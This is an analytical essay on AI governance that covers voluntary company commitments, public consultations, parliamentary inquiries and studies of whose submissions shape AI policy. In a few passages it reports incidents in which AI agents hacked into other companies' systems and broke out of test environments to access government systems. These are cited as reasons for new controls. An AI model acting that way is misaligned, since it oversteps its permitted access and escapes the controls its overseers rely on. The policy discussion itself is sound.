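- controls that monitor what models can do, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and prevent them from accessing other systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
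- an independent committee of the company's board that receives both sets of reports.

The provision on unintended access followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The external auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which required outside testing of models but no outside check on whether companies kept their promises. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord has no timetable and gives few details of how the audits will work. The accord is better than the 2023 text on checking but no more precise, judged by the recommendations of Wang and colleagues.

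Trump called the accord "morally binding". He planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, and said he would consult industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California described the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. AP also noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously committed to, some of what they promised.

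Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, where the public could read it, but a separate voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models before release was secret. The White House went over that framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August 2026 but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), civil-society advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework and develop it transparently.

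### Whether commitments lead to law or delay it

The clearest advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The Biden administration presented its commitments as an immediate way to address risks while it sought legislation. The 2026 accord took less than two weeks from Zuckerberg's conversation to the signing ceremony. Commitments also let companies try different methods before legislators choose one, and they can apply across borders more easily than a statute. No single legislature could have imposed the Seoul terms on companies based in the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

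Promises can also outlast the government that obtained them. Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the companies' 2023 commitments.

Legislators can later make a voluntary commitment legally binding, as California did with safety frameworks. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" for a national system. Like Anthropic when it backed SB 53, OpenAI would benefit from a law close to its existing practice.

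The opposing argument is that a public promise reduces the pressure to pass a law. In 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later, the federal government announced another voluntary agreement. The new agreement says only that "over time, it may make sense" to put the steps into law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks.

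The accord's origins give this argument some support, but they do not prove that the accord displaced a bill. Zuckerberg had been discussing regulation with the Speaker, who has great influence over which bills the House considers. However, on the day Trump signed the accord, he promised not to limit AI development or support calls for guardrails, so the realistic federal alternative that autumn may have been no agreement at all. Wang and colleagues also caution that voluntary and mandatory AI policies are both too new for there to be much evidence about which works better.

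Governments could reduce the risk of delay by giving each commitment an expiry date and requiring public progress reports before then. The reports would show legislators which promises companies had kept, and the expiry date would force a decision about the rest. But these measures would not solve the problem behind Anthropic's revision. A company that wants to pause but fears its rivals needs some assurance that they will stop too, and voluntary promises do not provide it because any company can withdraw.

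## How written consultations and parliamentary inquiries are run and answered

Companies and governments settled the voluntary commitments mostly in private. Written consultations and parliamentary inquiries are more open, because outsiders can submit evidence and often read what others submitted. But officials rarely have to do what respondents ask, and sometimes the law doesn't even require them to consider the submissions.

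### From question to revised policy

A typical consultation has seven stages, and views can get lost at any of them.

1. **Framing.** Officials decide what to ask. If they ask only how to carry out a plan, people who oppose the plan have no obvious place to say so.
2. **Publicity.** They announce the consultation. If they use only official websites and speeches to specialists, they will hear mostly from people who already follow the subject.
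3. **Submission.** People send in their views by a deadline. Large organisations have staff for this, while a small charity may need weeks to find the time.
4. **Sorting.** Officials group the replies by sender and subject, and decide how to treat near-identical letters from a campaign.
5. **Summary.** They describe what they heard, usually by theme. A detailed proposal can shrink to a phrase such as "some respondents raised concerns".
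6. **Government response.** Ministers or officials say which points they accept and, ideally, why they reject the others.
7. **Revised policy.** The government publishes a new text, which readers can compare with the earlier one if there was one.

A government can reasonably give one reply with good evidence more weight than a hundred without any, because a consultation is not a vote. Respondents can fairly expect an explanation, but not a guarantee that the most common view will prevail.

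### What the law requires

American agencies have the strictest duties when they make binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it makes the rule final, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. Courts expect the agency to answer significant comments and can block a rule if it doesn't. In June 2024, for example, the Supreme Court suspended enforcement of a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not adequately answered an objection in the comments. An agency may still reject every comment if it gives good reasons.

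A request for information, or request for comment, carries no such duty. Because the agency isn't proposing a rule, the Act does not require it to consider or answer the replies, and respondents have no rule to challenge in court. However, agencies usually issue these requests before they have settled on a policy, when arguments may have more effect. By the time an agency proposes a rule and must consider and answer comments, it has already made many decisions and is usually less likely to change its mind.

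Britain has no general law that requires the government to consult. A public body must do so if a statute requires it, or if its own promises or past practice have led people to expect it. If it chooses to consult, it must do so fairly. Courts apply four standards, the Gunning principles, which come from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent:

- the body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
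- it must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently;
- it must allow adequate time;
- it must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

The Supreme Court endorsed these standards in 2014, when it ruled against Haringey council in London. The council had consulted residents on cuts to council tax support in a way that implied there was no alternative. Courts can make a government consult again, but they leave the decision to ministers. In 2007 the High Court found that the government had consulted unlawfully on new nuclear power stations. Ministers consulted again and approved new stations the following year.

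### The American request on open model weights

The NTIA's 2024 consultation on open model weights was a request for comment, so the Administrative Procedure Act did not require the agency to respond to comments. President Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department, the NTIA's parent department, to base its report on the input it received, but gave members of the public no right to sue if officials ignored their comments.

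Alan Davidson, who led the NTIA, announced the consultation at the Center for Democracy & Technology in December 2023. The formal notice appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 20 February 2024, and people had 36 days to respond. The notice contained background material, definitions and nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. The NTIA asked what should count as "widely available" weights, how the risks and benefits of open models compared with those of closed ones, and what the government could do. Aaronson and Moreno found that most respondents answered only a few questions and that some seemed confused by them. A list this long lets specialists answer the questions they know about, but it makes replies hard to compare because few people answer the same ones.

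Of the 326 respondents, 241 were individuals. The rest included 30 firms, 25 universities and think tanks, 17 non-profits and nine trade associations. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that the NTIA had heard from insiders rather than the broad public, because it had done little to publicise the request beyond speeches in Washington and official channels. Their own figures make this less certain, because 81 of the individuals were anonymous and some gave only a profession, such as artist or systems engineer, so the number of insiders among them is unknown.

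In a speech on 21 March, six days before the consultation closed, Davidson said the agency had "listened to concerns" raised in it. In its July report, the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This suited companies that publish their weights and the anonymous respondents, who, according to Aaronson and Moreno, strongly favoured open models. The NTIA did not explain in the report how comments had influenced it, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them changed officials' minds.

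### The comparison with Australia and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compared the American request with an Australian consultation on responsible AI and a Colombian one on a national AI roadmap. They chose countries in different regions that had published the comments they received. For each consultation, they listed the respondents and grouped them by how the respondents described themselves. They also checked how officials publicised the consultation, what background material they supplied and whether they showed that they had used any of the replies.

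| Respondents | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total received | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Firms | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Non-profits | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| Trade associations | 3% | 7% | Not counted separately |
| Government bodies | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Other | 1% | 3% | 1% |

The figures for individuals are hard to compare across countries. Colombia asked respondents which sector they worked in, so a professor writing on her own behalf could count as academia there and as an individual in the United States. The Australian percentages cover only the 447 submissions the government published. If all 63 confidential submissions came from firms, the firms' share would rise from 24% to 33%.

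Some of the Australian figures also conflict. Aaronson and Moreno's table puts trade associations at 6.7% of submissions and counts 47 anonymous individuals, but their text gives 14.3% and 81. The table is probably right in both cases. Its counts add up to 447, and 30 trade associations are 6.7% of that total. The text's figures look like copying mistakes, because 14.3% is the table's figure for non-profits and 81 is the number of anonymous individuals in the American consultation. These errors don't affect the main finding that officials gave little sign of using what they received.

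Colombia is the strongest evidence for that finding. The science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened, but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent reported difficulty finding it. The consultation ran from 29 January to 6 February 2024. The ministry published the final roadmap six days later and claimed that citizens' feedback had "improved" it. Aaronson and Moreno found that it kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes that came from the consultation. When they asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and added relevant contributions. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry leaders beforehand. In Britain, this consultation could be challenged under the Gunning principles, both for the time allowed and for the information provided.

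Australia consulted more extensively. Its consultation ran for two months and included 12 roundtables and online meetings with 549 participants in total, whose names the government did not release. Public interest may have been unusually high because, during the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, the automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. In January 2024 the government published an interim response that linked respondents' concerns to specific measures and answered suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others. The government also set up a temporary expert group, which worked until September 2024.

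Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments had really changed policy in response to the comments, although Australia's expert group was a modest change. Their method relies on what officials disclosed, so it would miss a comment that persuaded an official who never mentioned it. But when officials don't explain their decisions, people have little reason to think that anyone listened. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people across member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation.

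### The UK's AI white paper

The British government consulted on its approach to AI regulation from March to June 2023. Its white paper proposed five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and get redress. Existing regulators would apply them in their own sectors, at first without a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI*.

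The government published its response in February 2024. It kept the five principles and still declined to legislate straight away, but it was now willing to consider binding requirements for companies developing the most powerful systems. Computer Weekly reported that the government said voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities.

The Bletchley summit and the work around it probably contributed more to this change than the written replies to the consultation did. Sunak announced the summit while the consultation was still open, and by February the government had held it and set up the AI Safety Institute. People who replied in June 2023 were also commenting on a plan for regulators across the whole economy, not on a proposal for frontier developers.

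In its response, the government did not commit to a date or say what would trigger legislation. In May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee tried to get a clearer answer by asking the government to explain its criteria for legislating, including any thresholds for computing power or model performance. It also called for quarterly reviews before Parliament.

### Canada and 11,300 submissions

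Canada's innovation department received more than 11,300 submissions when it consulted on a new national AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. Digital Journal's *Ottawa collected input on AI. Now what?* reported that the department called this its largest ever public consultation. A 28-member task force separately supplied 32 reports. The consultation covered research, skills, business adoption, infrastructure and security as well as safety, so frontier AI was only a small part of it.

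At ten minutes per submission, one official would need about 1,900 hours to read them all, or roughly a year's work. The department used AI tools to help review them, including some from the Canadian company Cohere. Aaronson and Moreno had suggested that governments use language models to summarise large numbers of comments. This saves time, but a summary built around common themes can miss an argument that only one person made, which may be the most useful one. Cohere also had a commercial interest in the strategy, which could affect public money and contracts for Canadian AI firms. That is a good reason for officials to check the results by reading a random sample themselves, although it doesn't show that Cohere's tools distorted anything.

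Elena Yunusov, who runs the Human Feedback Foundation, compared the task force's reports with the department's summary and found that many concrete ideas had become vaguer. Open-source AI came up repeatedly in the reports, for example in discussions of cybersecurity and access to AI tools, but hardly appeared in the summary. She also thought there was too little in the summary about non-profits compared with commercial growth. Her foundation is a non-profit, so she had a stake in the outcome, but others can check her comparison against the documents.

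The public's submissions are harder to check. Aaronson and Moreno left Canada out of their study because its government, for privacy reasons, does not publish all the comments it receives. If a department used AI to read thousands of submissions and did not publish them all, the public would have to trust both the software and the officials who chose what to include. The department could instead publish the submissions without names, along with the list of themes and the number of submissions under each.

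### How a parliamentary inquiry differs

In a consultation, the government asks questions about its own ideas and judges the replies. A parliamentary inquiry is run by a committee of legislators from several parties, which chooses the subject and treats the government as one of the witnesses. UK committees take written evidence, question people in public and usually publish the transcripts and submissions. They can recommend anything, but the government can reject their recommendations. It usually has two months to reply (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

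Ministers may face questions that other witnesses have already raised. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee, for instance, questioned Viscount Camrose in the thirteenth session of its inquiry into large language models (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

A committee's remit strongly affects what evidence it hears. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, took evidence on sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. In its September 2026 report, the committee concluded that large developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Two months later, a Commons committee with a business and science remit reported on the most capable models.

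### Guardrails for growth

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The committee argued that Britain would benefit from AI only if people trusted it, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, had damaged that trust.

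The inquiry held its first hearing on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put this evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and senior officials came last. This order meant the companies had to respond to their former staff, which they might never have had to do in a written consultation. None of the panels was for unions, rights groups or safety non-profits.

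Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told the MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough". He offered this as evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). But OpenAI made the decision alone, which was one of the committee's main concerns. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company's processes were rigorous and its deployed models were safe, but acknowledged that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

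Getting evidence from the government's own experts had been slower. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July for an earlier inquiry into AI and the workforce had been confirmed only that week.

The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a proposed regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit releases and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

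Several recommendations closely match what the committee heard, though some of the ideas are older than the inquiry.

| Evidence to the committee | Matching recommendation | Earlier source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking up | Protected channels for whistleblowers | California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers |
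| Companies use different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance | Ministers set limits and a regulator can require independent checks | Civil society guests at Bletchley asked for mandatory independent testing |
| Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models | Developers of high-risk systems must give them meaningful access | The UK's 2023 guidance suggested such access |
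| Incident reporting is fragmented | Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | The UK's 2023 guidance suggested voluntary reporting |
| Developers cannot reliably recall some models after others have copied them | Stronger safeguards for irreversible releases | A Bletchley roundtable made the same point |

The recommendation on whistleblowers has the clearest link to particular witnesses, because the former employees could describe the pressures at first hand. For the other recommendations, the hearings may have given MPs current examples and a reason to act on ideas that governments had known about for three years. The developers could defend their own judgement at the hearing, but the committee still recommended outside checks.

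The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after the first hearing, whereas the NTIA took about nine months from the executive order to its report. The faster schedule left outside groups little time to prepare evidence or comment on draft recommendations. The committee describes the wider inquiry as long-term, so it may hear from more of them.

### What the government did next

By the usual two-month convention, the government's formal reply is due by 18 January 2027. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, gave an early indication of his views on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists four things he wanted:

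- AI that does what people want, with users able to tell the system that it has gone wrong;
- developers that disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts who can check how developers manage those risks;
- technology that stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's points on incident reporting and independent checks overlap with the committee's recommendations, but he presented all four of his points as aims for an international agreement. He hoped the G20 countries would sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The committee also wanted international cooperation but had warned that it must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could prepare a bill but is not a commitment to one.

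His remarks don't show that the MPs' report had influenced him. He read to the Liaison Committee from a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend, in which AISI said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He had spoken that Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The MPs' report was at most one of several sources, and the private ones were more recent.

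Australia's government more explicitly linked its policy to a parliamentary inquiry. Its parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sent early advice to the Prime Minister on 12 October 2026. On 10 November, the government announced plans for mandatory independent evaluation, prompt incident reporting and a new AI safety regulator, and said these aligned with the committee's advice. The committee then published a final report with 46 recommendations, including placing evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Officials had probably begun work before the early advice arrived, because four weeks is a short time to design a new regulator. The committee may still have affected the details or made the announcement easier for ministers.

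## What studies of submissions show about whose evidence and priorities are taken up

Officials often don't say whether a submission changed anything, so researchers have studied the submissions themselves to find out. Most of this research is American, because most federal agencies have to post their proposed rules and the public's comments online. Researchers have studied comments on pollution and financial rules for decades. On AI, they have so far measured what evidence people submit and which subjects they raise, but not whether submissions changed a legal duty.

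### Business influence outside AI

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) is the best-known evidence that companies influence rules more than other commenters do. It analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had important influence over the final rules, but other commenters did not. Business influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies, with less data, had found little sign of a business advantage.

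Firms' advantage may depend on whether the agency adopts or drops a provision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* describes a study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The researchers compared commenters' positions with the outcome of each item on which the SEC had sought comment. Firms had an advantage of only about 1.2 percentage points on items that the SEC adopted, and were about 8.8 points behind on items that it dropped. Retail investors' positions matched the outcome better on dropped items, by about 7 points. The researchers suggest that rewriting a proposal is legally risky and costly, so an agency facing strong objections often finds it easier to abandon a provision. Ordinary investors may therefore have more power to block a provision than to add one.

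Mass letter-writing campaigns seem to achieve little. In these campaigns, an organisation writes a letter and its supporters send it in, sometimes with small changes. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper by Steven Balla and colleagues that was revised and published in a journal in 2022, covers more than 1,000 such campaigns on rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA acknowledged the campaigns to a limited degree, but the researchers found no matching effect on the substance of its rules.

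Besides submitting written comments, interest groups can lobby the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, when it reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that OMB reviewed. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

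### Citing a comment and acting on it

American agencies must answer significant comments on proposed rules, so they have a reason to cite a comment even if they don't act on it. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, traces how the legal basis for this duty has changed. For decades, courts treated an agency's failure to answer comments as a sign that its rule might be arbitrary. About ten years ago, the Supreme Court described answering comments as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act.

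Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 rules and found no change to the binding text behind about two-thirds of citations to comments. According to Tran and colleagues, Love also found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Counting citations as a measure of influence would therefore overstate the influence of these groups. They can best afford to sue, which may be why agencies take care to answer them.

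Love's result doesn't mean that two-thirds of the cited comments failed, because some people write to defend a proposal and want the agency to leave it alone. The remaining third is also uncertain evidence of success, because an agency may change a provision for its own reasons and cite a comment that happened to ask for the same change.

An older study suggests that agencies are more likely to act on some types of request than others. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, covers rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, but significantly less often when the comment was about substance. Agencies gave their most detailed answers to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed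 policy because of them, so a detailed reply is not good evidence that a comment had influence.

These figures may be too favourable for American rulemaking today. Love's data end in 2023, and Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, argue that the administration has since curtailed public participation in broad and novel ways.

### Tracking individual duties from draft to final rule

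*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) splits EPA rules into individual obligations and follows each one from the proposed to the final version. Most earlier studies analyzed whole rules or issues within them. The paper uses a smaller unit because a 200-page rule can contain hundreds of separate duties, and a commenter may care about only one deadline or exemption.

The researchers started with 36 sets of proposed and final rules from 2010 to 2022. To find obligations, they used software to pick out sentences with words such as "must" or "may not", and a language model to check the results. They matched 70,075 comments to the obligations each one discussed, then compared the proposed and final wording to see whether the EPA had kept, edited, substantially changed or dropped each obligation. Twenty-nine of the rules produced usable data, with 12,243 proposed obligations.

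The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Much of this gap may come from differences between rules, because controversial rules attract more comments and may also change more for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed ones. The margin of error ran from slightly lower odds to almost three times the odds, so the comments may have had no effect.

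Most changes had no visible connection to a comment. The EPA revised about 6,300 of the proposed obligations, while commenters addressed only 684. Even if the agency had revised all 684, about 89% of its revisions would have concerned other obligations. Fan and Yao suggest OMB review, internal technical work, legal deadlines and the threat of litigation as other causes. However, their software could analyse only about a third of the comments on these rules, partly because many commenters sent their views as attachments. The researchers recovered text from a sample of 1,634 attachments. Organisations often put detailed arguments in attachments, so commenters probably addressed some of the obligations that seemed to have received no comments.

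Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that chance could explain. Many obligations had both, which makes the comparison less informative.

Fan and Yao's other main result is that organisations were the majority of commenters on 13 of the 15 heavily discussed obligations that received only editorial changes, but on just 57 of the 100 that changed in substance. This result would be a weak basis for policy.

 

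The difference was unclear within individual rules. The researchers also had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organisations. Under a stricter method, organisations were the majority on only four of 111 obligations.

The most useful lesson may be that comparing wording doesn't reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones. Fan and Yao first classified changes with software that compared wording, then checked, for each obligation, whether a regulated company would have to behave differently. The software agreed with the human readers only slightly more often than chance, and the number of changes classed as editorial fell from 58 to 15. The same problem would arise with AI laws. Raising a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations would change one character but could exempt most of the developers the law covered.

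Estimates of how often agencies change proposed obligations differ widely. Fan and Yao found that the EPA dropped fewer than 2% of them. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, using rules from 2016 to 2026, reports that agencies removed most proposed obligations entirely and left only about a third unchanged. The two datasets cover different rules, but the way proposed obligations are matched to final ones may also explain part of the gap. Strict matching can count a rewritten obligation as removed, while loose matching can pair a removed obligation with a similar one elsewhere in the rule.

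### The evidence in comments on AI

Tran and colleagues studied an earlier step, the evidence that commenters supply, to test the idea that companies gain control over AI policy by flooding regulators with technical information. They searched the Federal Register and, from 208 results, chose 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. All 40 closely concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

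These calls drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. They also removed supplementary attachments, files without readable text and copies from letter-writing campaigns. That left 2,664 comments, or 19% of the total. The study describes 40 calls, but its detailed statistical model includes only 26, possibly because some calls had no comments left after the filtering.

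The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the citations, with separate instructions for extracting hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. It found about 90% of the sentences containing citations, and about 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct. The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations by type. Websites made up 54%, research articles 20%, government documents 19% and legal sources 6%.

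Longer comments naturally contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare groups at equal length. The model also allowed for organisations that always cite heavily and for consultations that invite more evidence than others. Its main result can be written as:

expected citations = 4.01 × group ratio × (length ÷ typical length)^1.261

| Commenter | Ratio to business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
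|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | Reference group | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |

Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4 (2^1.261). A business comment would therefore need to be almost twice the typical length to contain as many citations as a civil society comment of typical length. The differences among the bottom four groups in the table are too small to be statistically reliable.

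Groups also cited different kinds of sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses, but roughly three times as many legal sources. Companies may leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, comparing only individual businesses with civil society understates what industry as a whole supplies.

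Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. A company that describes its own unpublished test results may give officials new information without citing anything, while a campaign group can cite 30 papers that all favour its position. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues mention, respondents valued data and technical recommendations, which a comment can provide without citations. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning that the groups widen the range of options before officials. But Tran and colleagues did not record which options each comment supported, and a large number of citations is weak evidence that a group is open to several.

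### Who cites their own work

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference between sectors. The top 5% of commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 in all, made 54.8% of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

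About 16% of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. These figures don't support the researchers' suggestion that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. This finding rests on only 117 business citations, and the researchers present it as a subject for further study.

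Self-citation can be reasonable, since a developer's own report may be the only evidence about an unreleased model that nobody else has tested. But officials who receive the same organisation's work in several consultations could mistake repetition for independent confirmation. They could reduce this risk by asking commenters to mark which sources they wrote or paid for.

### The consultation on the US AI Action Plan

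The largest American consultation on AI was on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The White House asked for views on 6 February 2025, closed the consultation on 15 March, published 10,068 responses on 24 April and released the plan in July. The responses probably make up much of the collection that Tran and colleagues started with, so the studies are not fully independent.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 responses closely and used a language model to classify the full set. The model discarded 485 responses that made no usable policy point and gave each of the others two labels from a list of six outlooks. These included "accelerationist", for people who want faster development and less regulation, and "safety advocate", for those most worried about catastrophic risks.

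Industry broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, but it was divided. Established suppliers of business technology often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Large AI developers, internet platforms and venture capital firms leaned towards accelerating AI development. Hardly any company other than Anthropic made safety its priority. Civil society put more weight on trust, civil liberties, copyright and protection from harm.

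Two features of the method make this contrast less clear. Carvão and colleagues' "civil society" category includes individuals, governments, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The researchers also instructed the model to label a comment "national security hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition. The government had asked how to maintain American dominance in AI, so a respondent could get that label just for politely repeating the government's aim. The respondents also chose to take part, so their responses may not be the representative snapshot of American opinion that the researchers call them.

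Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith's *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024) examined responses to EU consultations on AI. All types of group supported some regulation, but businesses were less worried about AI's drawbacks and preferred looser rules. Like the work of Carvão and colleagues, the paper covers preferences, which are only a starting point for studying influence.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the American responses with the finished plan using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on their lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

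### Whether shared topics show influence

The dates make it hard to establish that companies set the plan's agenda. According to NITRD, the federal computing research programme that helped run the consultation, the plan's purpose came from an executive order of 23 January 2025, two weeks before the government asked for comments. The order called for action to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. Even if officials had ignored all 10,068 responses, the plan would probably still have resembled the companies' letters more than those of individuals.

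Companies may have influenced the executive order, but comments written afterwards cannot show that. The similarity may also partly reflect the government's influence on the comments, because respondents adapt to the question. A company that wants a favour from an administration focused on competition with China has good reason to write about that competition.

Submissions on the same topic can also take different positions. Someone who wants strict controls on chip exports will use many of the same words as someone who wants to abolish them. Style matters too, because corporate lawyers and officials both write in the language of policy, while an illustrator who has lost work may describe her own life. A topic model could place the lawyer's submission closer to the plan even if officials granted the illustrator's request and not the lawyer's.

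The White House's actions on the day it released the plan illustrate the difficulty. IAPP's *AI in every home*, from a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that the president also signed three executive orders, which, unlike the plan, bind federal agencies. One concerned faster permits for data centres and another concerned exports of American AI technology. Both fit the priorities that Carvão and colleagues found in industry's responses, which included infrastructure and the spread of American technology abroad. The third order opposed "woke AI" in the federal government, an aim that was not among those priorities. IAPP traces the plan's ideas to various parts of the administration, and the orders may have similar origins.

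Karakanta and colleagues' result is better evidence of who did not influence the plan than of who did. If thousands of individuals raised concerns that hardly appear in the plan, their comments probably did little to set its agenda. Even this inference is uncertain, because the government could address a subject such as copyright elsewhere.

A stronger test would compare specific proposals in the comments with what the plan added to the January order, and check how many equally specific proposals were not adopted. Influence would be a more plausible explanation if the plan repeatedly matched the position of one group of companies on points where others disagreed and which the order had not already settled.

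### Evidence, topics and changes in the text

In the comments that Tran and colleagues examined, businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations, yet Karakanta and colleagues found the Action Plan closest to business concerns. If companies did influence the plan, the number of sources they cited was probably not the reason. They may have offered information nobody else had or spoken to officials privately, or the administration may already have wanted the same things.

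Civil society groups may therefore gain little from adding more references to their submissions. The research on ordinary rules gives them some reason to request a specific change to a provision. But that research mostly covers environmental and financial regulators with long experience of rulemaking, and may not apply to a White House strategy written in six months.

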